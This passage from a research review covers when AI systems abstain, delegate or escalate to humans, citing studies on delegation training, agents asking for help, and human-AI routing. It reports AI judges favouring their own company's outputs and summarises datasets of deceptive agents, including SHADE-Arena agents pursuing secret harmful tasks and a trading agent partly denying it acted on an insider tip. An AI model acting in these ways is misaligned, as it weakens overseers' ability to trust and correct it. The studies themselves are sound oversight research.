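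R = correct − τ · answered

where each term is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, and τ is the confidence threshold. Training compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same question. If every response is an answer, each one loses the same τ, which cancels out of the comparison. The model can learn from the cost of answering only when it sometimes abstains. A model that almost never does, like those in the RiskEval study, would have few such examples to learn from.

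### Choosing to delegate before answering

A model can also hand over a problem before attempting it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose when to do this. They let each model try every training problem five times and labelled the problem "self-solve" or "delegate" according to the results. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the right label. The delegated problems were meant for a stronger model, but a person could receive them instead.

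The main measure, macro F1, averages the quality of the decisions to solve and the decisions to delegate, so a model that attempts everything scores badly. Reinforcement learning raised the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on mathematics from 0.51 to 0.80 without reducing its ability to solve problems. Supervised training on the labels alone left the same model with 13% of its original performance in mathematics. This loss also undermines the model's self-assessment, because the labels no longer describe what it can solve.

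The learned choice transferred to other subjects, though unevenly. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored 0.79 and 0.78 on mathematics after training on science, nearly as high as after training on mathematics. After training on mathematics, the smaller model scored 0.63 on science but the larger only 0.51. Training on either subject raised their scores on programming problems from 0.36 and 0.41 to between 0.57 and 0.64.

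Even after those gains, the models delegated too rarely. They attempted 83% to 92% of the programming problems but could solve only 57% to 68%. Even with a perfect ranking, 24% to 35% of their attempts would have failed, depending on the model and its training.

Yang and colleagues took their mathematics problems from three benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a model could do well just by recognising the benchmark. To test for this, they shuffled each model's decisions within each benchmark, keeping the number of delegations from each the same. Macro F1 fell by 3 to 10 percentage points, so the models had learned something about individual problems, but they could have got much of their score from recognising the benchmark alone.

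The study checked whether the decisions reflected the model's own ability or general difficulty by using a different small model, OLMoE, as a measure of difficulty. On programming problems, the decision to attempt a problem correlated with the model's own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for OLMoE's success rate. The correlation with OLMoE's success rate, after controlling for the model's own, was only 0.04 to 0.09. This is evidence of some self-knowledge, but one small model is a rough measure of difficulty, so the remaining correlation with the model's own success may partly reflect difficulty that OLMoE's results did not capture.

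### AI judges that escalate

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output. The judge can decide the comparisons it is confident about and escalate the rest to a stronger judge or a person. A developer can set the confidence threshold so that accepted verdicts agree with human ones at a given rate. Any guarantee of that rate again depends on exchangeability, which a new kind of answer or a new judge model can break.

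One simple rule of this type accepts a verdict when all four AI judges agree and sends the case to a clinician when they don't. In Afrasyab's clinical data, the judges agreed on 37 of the 50 human-reviewed replies, so the rule would escalate 26%. The stricter clinician disagreed with 8 of the 37 accepted verdicts (22%) and the more lenient one with 5 (14%). If the system had instead accepted every reply that at least three judges approved and rejected the others, the clinicians would have disagreed with 30% and 28% of its verdicts. Disagreement between judges was therefore a useful signal, although the sample is small.

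All the remaining errors were in the dangerous direction, with the four judges approving a reply that a clinician considered overconfident. Adding a stronger judge for split cases would not catch these errors, because they would never reach it.

The result of escalating a reply would have depended heavily on which clinician reviewed it. Of the 13 replies on which the judges split, one clinician approved 3 and the other approved 9.

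Judges can also favour models from their own company. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies over-committed, while the other three judges averaged 30% for the same replies. This was partly because GPT-5.5 judged every model leniently. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimated that a gap of about 10 percentage points remained. For GPT-5.5 alone, this could be chance, but chance would not easily explain the favouritism found across the four companies together. A pipeline that uses a model to decide which of its own outputs need review may therefore escalate too few.

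### Confidence in coding tasks

A confidence threshold that works for question answering may not work for coding. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?*, a small study posted on a forum in 2026, examined 2,004 decisions by two older models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Confidence was informative on structured question-answering tasks but of little value on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for a model to fix. The author considers this difference between domains more reliable than the exact figures, which may not hold for other models or benchmarks. An exploratory comparison with self-consistency covered only 110 cases.

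In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues studied coding in more detail, testing three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. After one copy of a model wrote a fix, another copy inspected it and estimated the chance that it worked. The second copy could read the code but not run the tests. In other versions, it made its estimate before the work began, or looked for bugs in the finished fix before estimating.

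| Model | Actual success | Predicted after finishing | AUROC before starting | AUROC after finishing | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three were far too confident, and their estimates barely separated good fixes from bad ones. Estimates made before the work began ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after it, even with less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix reassures the reviewer. In one case, the estimate rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewing copy saw a fix that turned out to be wrong. But with 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC between methods could be due to chance.

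Looking for bugs reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by about the same amount, so it improved calibration but not the ranking of good fixes above bad ones. A standard rescaling of the estimates improved calibration more, cutting the error from 0.42 to 0.01, but it also leaves the ranking unchanged.

Even a gate with a perfect ranking would have to escalate 61% to 76% of these tasks to reduce selective risk to 10%, according to Kotte's bound from the theory section. These rankings are so close to random that a gate using them would have to escalate nearly all the tasks. Checking whether the models agreed would not have helped much either, because the three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks before starting, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

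Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates during the work, when a person could still step in. Claude's average confidence was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. It fell by similar amounts on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. A 50% threshold would probably let most tasks continue at the first check and send most to a person by the last, with little change in how well it identified failures. The developer would have to set a separate threshold for each stage, and the extra escalations late in a task would be weak evidence that the task was in trouble.

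## Experiments with agents that ask for help in new environments

When an agent takes many steps, the value of asking for help depends on when it asks. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of deleting the wrong folder, which would cost $100, and a person can check the command without error for $1. Asking before the deletion saves $19 on average. After a wrong deletion, the chance of failure is 100%, but asking saves nothing. A rule that escalates when the estimated risk is high could therefore wait until help is useless. Help can also be useless if the person answers too late, as robotaxi companies have found when their cars request confirmation.

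Lin and colleagues call the relevant quantity "intervention advantage", the expected gain from stepping in now instead of letting the agent continue. A risk threshold works only if this gain rises with the risk. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) compares the value of deferring now with that of deferring at the next step, so the system may hand over before anything has gone wrong. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent continually updates its estimated chance of success and hands over when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks. The paper's regret bound requires that estimate to be calibrated, and in its simulations the method failed when the estimate was not.

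Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no prior knowledge can't safely learn by trying them. Their agent instead asks a mentor whenever its situation is unlike those it has seen. They prove that, over time, the agent's average shortfall relative to the mentor approaches zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks for help.

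This can take a very long time. After T steps, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10. The proof also assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are. If its measure leaves out the thing that has changed, it will treat a new situation as familiar and act without asking for help.

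### A coin in the wrong place

An experiment with the simple video game CoinRun showed how an agent can ask for help too late. The player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run right and ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent learned a goal that matched the intended one in training but not in the new environment.

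When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained on the test levels, chose its next action. Trinh and colleagues tried five rules for when to ask, all based on the probabilities that the first agent assigned to its actions. One rule made it ask when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. They set each rule's threshold at a percentile of its scores in the training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile led to requests on about 20% of steps in the test levels too, even though the agent was pursuing the wrong goal there.

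All five rules did better than no help, but the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin. Most requests came after it had passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall. This makes sense if action probabilities reflect uncertainty about how to pursue the learned goal. An agent that has learned to run right has little reason to be uncertain as it jumps over a coin, but at the wall it can't go any further.

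Asking at random did significantly better than any of the five rules with the same number of requests. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests are spread over the whole level, so some come while the expert can still steer the agent to the coin. If an agent asks on 10% of steps, the chance of at least one request in the 20 steps before the coin is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An agent that asks only at the wall gets no help during those steps.

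For separate cases, such as posts to moderate, random escalation leaves the error rate among accepted cases unchanged, so any score with an AUROC above 0.5 should beat it. But for agents, a score can be better than chance at identifying steps where the agent is in trouble and still do worse than random asking, because it identifies them too late. Experiments on agents therefore need random asking as a baseline, even when they report an AUROC.

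### Features the agent never learned

Trinh and colleagues next tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns what normal inputs look like and flags those that differ. Given the raw screen images, it barely beat the five action rules, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels. It did better with the agent's internal features, performing about as well as asking for help at random. Its requests were spread throughout the level and showed no connection with the coin.

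To find out how much better a rule could do, they trained two helper policies directly on the test levels. At each step, a helper decided whether the agent or the expert should act. Both helpers far outperformed every other method, and even the expert playing alone, but they asked at different times:

| Helper's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
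| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that read the screen asked the expert for help when the coin appeared. The one that read the agent's features asked near ledges, wherever the coin was. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so letting the expert handle those jumps was a good way to reach coins without detecting them. This shortcut would probably fail in levels without coins on ledges.

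Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. In training, running right always led to the reward, so the agent did not have to recognise the coin. The evidence is indirect, since the features could contain some information about the coin that the helper did not use. Training a probe to detect the coin from those features would test this more directly.

If the conclusion is right, it limits the case for model-side information. Signals from a model's hidden state sometimes carry over to new subjects better than the question-side effect does, but they cannot flag a feature the model never represented. This is probably a bigger problem for an agent trained on one narrow task than for a language model, whose training encourages it to represent almost any topic people write about. For a narrow agent, the escalation rule may need direct access to the environment.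 Deep SVDD's poor results on raw images show that access alone isn't enough, because the rule must also pick out the changes that matter.

### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, tested whether these results held beyond CoinRun. It introduced YRC-Bench, which covers three maze tasks, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. In each, an agent that had mastered one set of tasks faced a different set, such as mazes of another size or blocks in new colours. An expert could take over at any step and later hand back control. The study compared 23 methods for deciding whether the agent or the expert should act, and trained and tested over 2,600 policies.

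The researchers scored each policy on its success and subtracted a penalty for every step the expert took. The penalty was α times the expert's average reward per step, and the researchers averaged performance over values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 1, leaving the whole task to the expert scored about zero.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Counting first places makes the results look more inconsistent than they were, because many of the methods were variants of one another and split the wins. For example, five were thresholds on closely related confidence scores. As a group, confidence thresholds did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments.

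The study also tested a way to choose a threshold before the shift. Danesh and colleagues deliberately trained a weak agent that struggled even on the original tasks, used the competent agent as its expert, and picked the threshold that worked best for this pair. In most environments, a threshold chosen under the real test conditions would have done little better. CoinRun, here with a change in difficulty instead of a displaced coin, was one of two clear exceptions. The method still requires a rough idea of how badly the agent will do in the new environment, and the researchers left out environments where they could not produce a suitably weak agent.

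Improving the rules made more difference than improving the thresholds. Policies trained by reinforcement learning under the test conditions did substantially better in ten environments. Of these policies, those given raw observations beat those limited to the agent's internal features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19. This agrees with the CoinRun result. But the policies were trained on the test tasks with the test expert, so the comparison mainly shows which inputs would help a system that keeps learning after deployment. It doesn't show that a rule based on raw observations would work in a new environment without first being trained there.

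The experts were trained agents or scripted programs, available at any step for a fixed penalty. A person who had to take control of a robot arm for one step at a time, perhaps dozens of times per task, would find it much harder to help.

### Training a model to recognise insufficient evidence

An agent that can move can also look again when uncertain. *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated robots that search unfamiliar homes for an object such as a bed. A robot ends its search by stopping near the object, so it can't correct a wrong stop. Object detectors often mistake a distant sofa for a bed, with high confidence.

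Wu and colleagues compared two ways for a vision-language model to check what the detector found. One version answered yes or no and deferred when its confidence was below a threshold, which they chose on validation images and kept fixed. The other could also answer "uncertain", and they trained it to do so when the object filled less than 2% of the image, was partly hidden or was more than three metres away. Deferring meant gathering more views instead of calling a person, but the system still had to recognise when it couldn't yet decide.

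| Test images | Poor views deferred, threshold | Poor views deferred, "uncertain" class | Wrong objects accepted, threshold | Wrong objects accepted, "uncertain" class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection of homes | 81.4% | 84.6% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Another collection | 63.7% | 82.1% | 17.9% | 8.6% |
| Rendered hard cases | 46.8% | 79.2% | 23.4% | 9.8% |

The two versions deferred about equally often on familiar data, but the fixed threshold got much worse as the images changed. The "uncertain" class probably did better because it depends on size, distance and obstruction, which make an object hard to identify in any home. Unlike a shortcut, these input features reflect a real cause of error.

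The comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra class. Both versions trained on the same images, including poor views, but the yes-or-no version learned to name the object even in those views. That may have made it confident when it should have deferred, especially on the rendered cases, which resemble some of the training images. The version with the "uncertain" class also combined up to four views and had an extra round of training on its mistakes. A simpler version that used a single view deferred on only about 67% of poor views from the familiar collection, fewer than the threshold did. The results on the other collection of homes are the best evidence for the whole method.

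The class also does not cover everything that could make a decision unreliable. For example, a daybed arranged to look like a sofa can mislead the system even in a clear, close view.

Catching wrong stops also did little to raise overall success. In tests with one navigation system, the full method cut the share of episodes that ended in a wrong stop from 19.4% to 6.4%, and the share that failed because the robot wrongly rejected or abandoned a correct object from 13.8% to 9.3%. Overall success rose only from 63.6% to 66.1% because many of the episodes that continued then failed in other ways, such as running out of time or hitting something. Deferring was less useful without a way to settle the question. When the robot could answer "uncertain" but had no policy for approaching the object, wrong stops fell to 8.7% but wrong rejections rose to 15.1%.

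### Confidence and random asking in language-model agents

An experiment with language-model agents provides some evidence in favour of confidence thresholds. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) let a smaller language model pass individual steps to a larger one. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, the smaller Qwen3 model completed 68.3% of tasks alone. With GPT-5.2 handling about 15% of steps, it completed 80.8% when those steps were chosen using its output probabilities and 77.0% when they were chosen at random. GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%.

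Random asking thus produced about 70% of the gain from confidence-based asking. The difference between the two is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, although confidence-based asking also beat random asking with the other models and in a maze task. The researchers set the threshold on similar tasks, so the experiment doesn't test a new environment.

As in CoinRun, the requests for help in ALFWorld clustered late. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest that the smaller model becomes less certain as a failing attempt goes on. Late help may be more useful in ALFWorld than in CoinRun because an agent with enough steps left can often undo a mistake, such as picking up the wrong object.

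Asking for help can also change the distribution of confidence scores. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold while the smaller model worked alone. When the larger model took over some steps, the smaller one then faced different situations, and the number of requests differed slightly from the target. An agent's requests can therefore cause a distribution shift even in a familiar environment.

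### Errors that come early

Experiments by Lin and colleagues show how early an agent may have to ask for help. The researchers ran two small open models on ALFWorld with a 50-step limit and, at each step, asked the model for its confidence in its action and in eventual success. An expert planner calculated how many steps remained to the goal, and the researchers counted an action as an error if it increased that number.

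| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Average point of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average confidence in the action at the first error | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Success rate of episodes with an error | 10% | 8% |
| AUROC of the stated chance of success | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| AUROC of a step counter | 0.76 | 0.77 |

For Llama, the study's other figures imply an average confidence of roughly 0.84 over all actions, about the same as its confidence at the first error. Asking for help when this score falls below a threshold would therefore probably catch the first error only slightly more often than asking at random.

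Judging from the overall success rates, Qwen succeeded in about 78% of the episodes without an error and Llama in about 71%. Some of the difference between episodes with and without an error arises because difficult tasks cause both errors and failures. But in about six out of ten episodes with an error, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, and most of those episodes still failed. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent on recovery. An error can therefore reduce the chance of success even if the agent can undo it.

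In the last ten steps, Qwen overestimated its chance of success by 42 percentage points and Llama by 83. A simple model that used only the number of steps taken was much better at predicting which episodes would succeed, because those still running after many steps usually failed. But this model gives every episode the same score at a given step, so it can't identify which of 100 agents at step 5 needs help. Despite its high AUROC, it would be of little use for timely requests for help.

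The result was different on the question set HotpotQA, where the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro usually finished in two or three steps. The step counter was therefore no better than guessing, and the model's stated confidence ranked episodes better, although the model was still overconfident at every step.

### Asking about missing information

An agent cannot ask for some information at the start of a task because it has not yet discovered that it needs it. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agent could ask questions, and a language model playing the human answered any that matched one of these details.

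Four models that were among the best in early 2026 solved 86–91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 5–39% when they had to ask for missing details. On software tasks, their success rate fell from 67–85% to 1–9%. The models also failed in different ways, which supports the advice in *Act or Escalate?* to measure a model's escalation behaviour before deploying it. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing details. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, but nearly half of its questions were irrelevant.

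An agent had to find all the missing details to solve a task, so one that finds 61% of them can still fail most tasks. If a task is missing four details and the agent has an independent 61% chance of finding each, it finds all four 14% of the time. With three independent attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, close to Claude's actual success rate of 39%.

When the researchers stopped Claude from exploring the database, the share of missing details it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An escalation check that runs only before the work begins would therefore miss most of these details. The agent has to look for them as it works and ask before it builds on a wrong assumption.

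Reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones helped a 32-billion-parameter model ask better questions and solve more tasks. The gains carried over between database and software work, which suggests that the model learned more than which details are usually missing in one subject. However, every task in the benchmark was missing details, so the model may also have learned to expect details to be missing. This could lead it to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary use, where many requests are complete.

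## Experiments with human reviewers

Escalating a wrong output fixes it only if the reviewer gets the case right, and escalating a correct one does harm if the reviewer gets it wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, express this as a sum. If the reviewer's answer replaces the AI's on every escalated case, then

system accuracy = AI accuracy + G − L

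where G is the share of all cases that the system escalates when the AI is wrong and the reviewer is right, and L is the share that it escalates when the AI is right and the reviewer is wrong. A gate can be good at finding the AI's errors and still gain little, because cases that are hard for an AI system are often hard for people too. When the combination beats both the AI alone and people alone, researchers call it complementarity.

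### Small gains from routing

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for complementarity on 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, factual search, long documents and deception. They had GPT-5-mini answer each question 20 times and used its most common answer. They also collected at least three human answers per question from a pool of over 420 lay participants. Participants could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

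Xu and colleagues dropped one source of questions because the AI answered 98.3% of them correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate the AI's stated confidence and choose thresholds, then tested the routing rules on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, and a majority vote of three people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points higher than the AI alone, or about four more correct answers. The researchers estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small. The test would have a 5% chance of a false alarm even if there were no effect, so the result can't show whether routing helped slightly or not at all.

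A large gain would have been hard to achieve. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. Judging from the accuracy figures, the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28%, so escalating questions at random would have introduced about three times as many errors as it corrected. Even if the gate had escalated all of the AI's errors and nothing else, people would have corrected only about 29% of them.

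The researchers also looked separately at the 122 test-set questions on which the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 37.7% of them and the majority vote on 35.2%. Low confidence identified hard questions, but they were at least as hard for people.

Expert reviewers might do better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) paired 23 expert quiz players with 16 AI agents, and the teams beat both the players and the agents alone. The players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from a correct AI suggestion, and misleading suggestions led them astray in 1.7%. The players decided when to delegate, whereas an escalation gate makes that decision for the reviewer.

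People and AI were more evenly matched in the larger follow-up by Shi and colleagues, which covered 3,957 safety-related questions and 416 raters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3% of the questions, and majority votes of lay raters were right on 62.5%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so sending only those questions to people would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini 3 Flash did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was more accurate than people overall. A developer choosing where to send doubtful cases can therefore gain more from a less accurate reviewer whose mistakes differ from the model's.

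Routing still captured almost none of this potential. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence score and type of reviewer, it averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the people, even though the researchers used the test results to pick the best rule for each combination. Many of the missed corrections were on questions that the AI got wrong every time. For example, in 39 cases where a robot should have refused a household task as unsafe, people answered correctly but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts. Because the five answers matched, a rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer.

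### Confidence when judging deception

In three of the datasets used by Xu and colleagues, the task is to judge whether an AI assistant is behaving suspiciously. In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor may be trying to get a user to click a suspicious link or run hidden code. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent may pursue a harmful secret task alongside an ordinary one, such as organising emails. Web of Lies contains conversations in which an assistant may be defending false answers.

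The researchers tried 39 ways of computing confidence from GPT-5-mini's answers to these questions. The highest AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. When the other subjects were included, the best method reached 0.81, although part of that may come from telling easy datasets from hard ones.

People had more to contribute on deception than on most other subjects. On Hidden Agenda, they answered 83.3% of the test questions correctly, and the AI answered 81.7% correctly. People were better at noticing social manipulation, and the AI was better at noticing technical threats. Escalation could have combined these strengths, but the AI's confidence was no help in choosing which cases to send to people.

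Some of the AI's confident errors may be errors in the labels. SHADE-Arena labels a transcript deceptive only if the agent completed its secret task, so an AI judge that flagged a failed attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues read one transcript labelled innocent and found the data theft that the AI had described. Such labels would make any good confidence score look worse.

There is also some evidence that a better confidence score is possible. Shi and colleagues trained an add-on to the open model Qwen3.5-9B that reads the model's reasoning and answer and predicts whether the answer is right. Its average AUROC on SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for agreement among five answers. On SHADE-Arena alone, the figures were 0.67 and 0.56. The model gave five identical answers to 62% of the SHADE-Arena questions, and agreement could not separate right answers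 from wrong ones within that group. However, the add-on's training questions came from the same collection, so these results don't show that it would recognise errors about an unfamiliar form of deception.

### Why fact-checking went better

An earlier study found a clear gain from routing. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI system with a search engine to check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. The AI made 50 attempts at each sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave the most common verdict. If this share was 0.62 or lower, the human majority decided.

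| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Best routing | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI on low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |

The last two rows explain most of the difference. In the fact-checking study, people beat the AI by 10.8 points on the 280 low-confidence sentences. These were 15% of the total, so the overall gain was 1.6 points. In the later study, people had no advantage on the low-confidence questions.

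The type of task seems to matter a good deal. On the factual search questions in the later study, routing also gained 1.6 points, but that was only three questions out of 180. People can look up a fact they don't know, but a web search helps less with a graduate-level physics problem. More fact-checkers also voted on each item, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because it worked well on the same sentences they used to measure the fact-checking gain, which may account for part of that gain. They acknowledge that they didn't test the threshold on separate data. The choice probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because a range of thresholds beat the AI alone. Neither study tested an unannounced shift. Xu and colleagues compared subjects, but they set the threshold for each one using questions of the same kind.

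### Showing reviewers the AI's suggestions

A system that escalates a case can also give the reviewer the AI's work so far. On the low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues showed 46 people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Average individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI's main answer was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this pattern to overreliance, but the suggestions did not make people less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. They mostly failed to help on those questions.

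Shi and colleagues found harm when raters saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order, without its confidence. The raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on the rest. The overall figure therefore hid the loss of nearly half the raters' useful corrections. The study didn't randomly assign people to conditions, so differences between the groups could account for part of the change.

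One case shows how a correct escalation can still end in a wrong answer. An AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tip. The dataset labeled the report as not deceptive because the agent had disclosed the tip, though this is debatable, since the agent also denied having acted directly on it. Sonnet wrongly judged the report deceptive, but with low confidence, so a gate would have escalated the case. The three people who judged the report unaided all gave the expected answer, while the three who saw Sonnet's suggestions all gave the wrong one, even though the suggestions included the right answer.

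Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help for people reviewing their low-confidence sentences. The only one that significantly raised average accuracy showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. Where the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided. Showing the reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to about 85% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided reviewers where it was wrong.

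With the quotations and a majority vote, people got 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences right, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of them had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain. By a later round, average unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and accuracy was lower when people saw the AI's full output and its confidence. An organisation that tests a review screen on new staff may therefore need to test it again once they have experience.

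### Telling reviewers that the AI deferred

Reviewers may also behave differently if they know why a case has reached them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80, but the accompanying message varied. The table gives average accuracy. (The right-hand column is worked out from the averages that the paper reports.)

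| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 57% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Reviewers did better when told that the AI had deferred an image to them, but worse when shown its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew an image was difficult. The benefit of the deferral message may not carry over to a real review queue. In the experiment, the message appeared on only half the photographs, so it made them stand out. Staff who review only escalated cases would see it every time.

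Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, showing the prediction would help only when the AI was right on more than

8.7 / (5.1 + 8.7) = 63%

of the escalated cases. The AI in the fact-checking study was right on 60.5% of its low-confidence cases, slightly below that level. A distribution shift could push a system from one side of such a line to the other, so a screen that helped reviewers before the shift might mislead them after it.

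The experiment also suggests that past records can overstate reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases. Individual volunteers had been right on about 96% of the images that the researchers used to design the deferral rule, but the participants were right on only about 60% of the deferred images. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the participants were beginners and the researchers had chosen images so that the AI was right on exactly half. Still, a designer who assumed 96% accuracy on escalated images would probably be far too optimistic.

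Another option is to show the AI's predictions but withhold the doubtful ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making treatment decisions. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily, but increased false negatives. The researchers used the true diagnoses, with some deliberate noise, to decide what to withhold. A real system would have to rely on a confidence score, which distribution shift could make much less accurate.

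### A threshold that depends on the reviewers

In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (2024), Konuk, Welch and colleagues measured how many cases a system should escalate. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients at 20 medical centres, with assessments from about 14 doctors per patient. For each threshold, they added the AI's errors on the cases it kept to the doctors' errors on the rest.

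As the system escalated more cases, the total number of errors first fell and then rose. The system first escalated the cases where the AI was least certain, and the doctors did better on these. Beyond a certain point, it was escalating cases that the AI handled better than the doctors did. The best threshold is where the AI and the doctors are equally likely to be wrong about the next case. That point comes later when the doctors are more accurate, so a hospital with specialists should escalate more cases than one with trainees, even if both use the same AI.

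On images from hospitals or ultrasound machines absent from the training data, the AI lost its advantage over the doctors, and the best results required more human review. Still, on unfamiliar machines the combination had an F1 score about 4% higher than either the AI or the doctors alone, while doctors saw only a quarter of the patients. That result assumes the best deferral threshold for the new machines, but Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not transfer, and they recommend collecting data in the new setting. The study also used doctors' existing assessments, so it could not measure how doctors would respond if they knew an AI had deferred to them.

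### Unfamiliar cases and more of them

The images in the ultrasound study were unfamiliar to the AI but not necessarily to the doctors. The studies by Xu, Jain, Bondi, Shi and their colleagues didn't switch reviewers to a new kind of case without warning or suddenly increase their workload. These experiments therefore don't show how accurate reviewers would be during a shift that affects both them and the AI.

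Shi and colleagues ran the closest test. They fitted a threshold on six datasets and applied it to two they had held out, SHADE-Arena and CulturalBench (a set of questions about customs around the world). The table shows the results.

| Dataset and AI | AI alone | With escalation | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, Sonnet | 72.8% | 74.1% | 83.7% |
| CulturalBench, Gemini | 67.0% | 67.6% | 83.5% |
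| SHADE-Arena, Sonnet | 68.9% | 68.9% | 84.9% |
| SHADE-Arena, Gemini | 71.7% | 71.7% | 84.0% |

The thresholds did no harm on the new subjects, but they helped little. Gemini's threshold helped little mainly because it escalated only 54 of the 3,163 test questions across all eight datasets to people. On CulturalBench, people alone would have scored 71.0%, more than Gemini with escalation.

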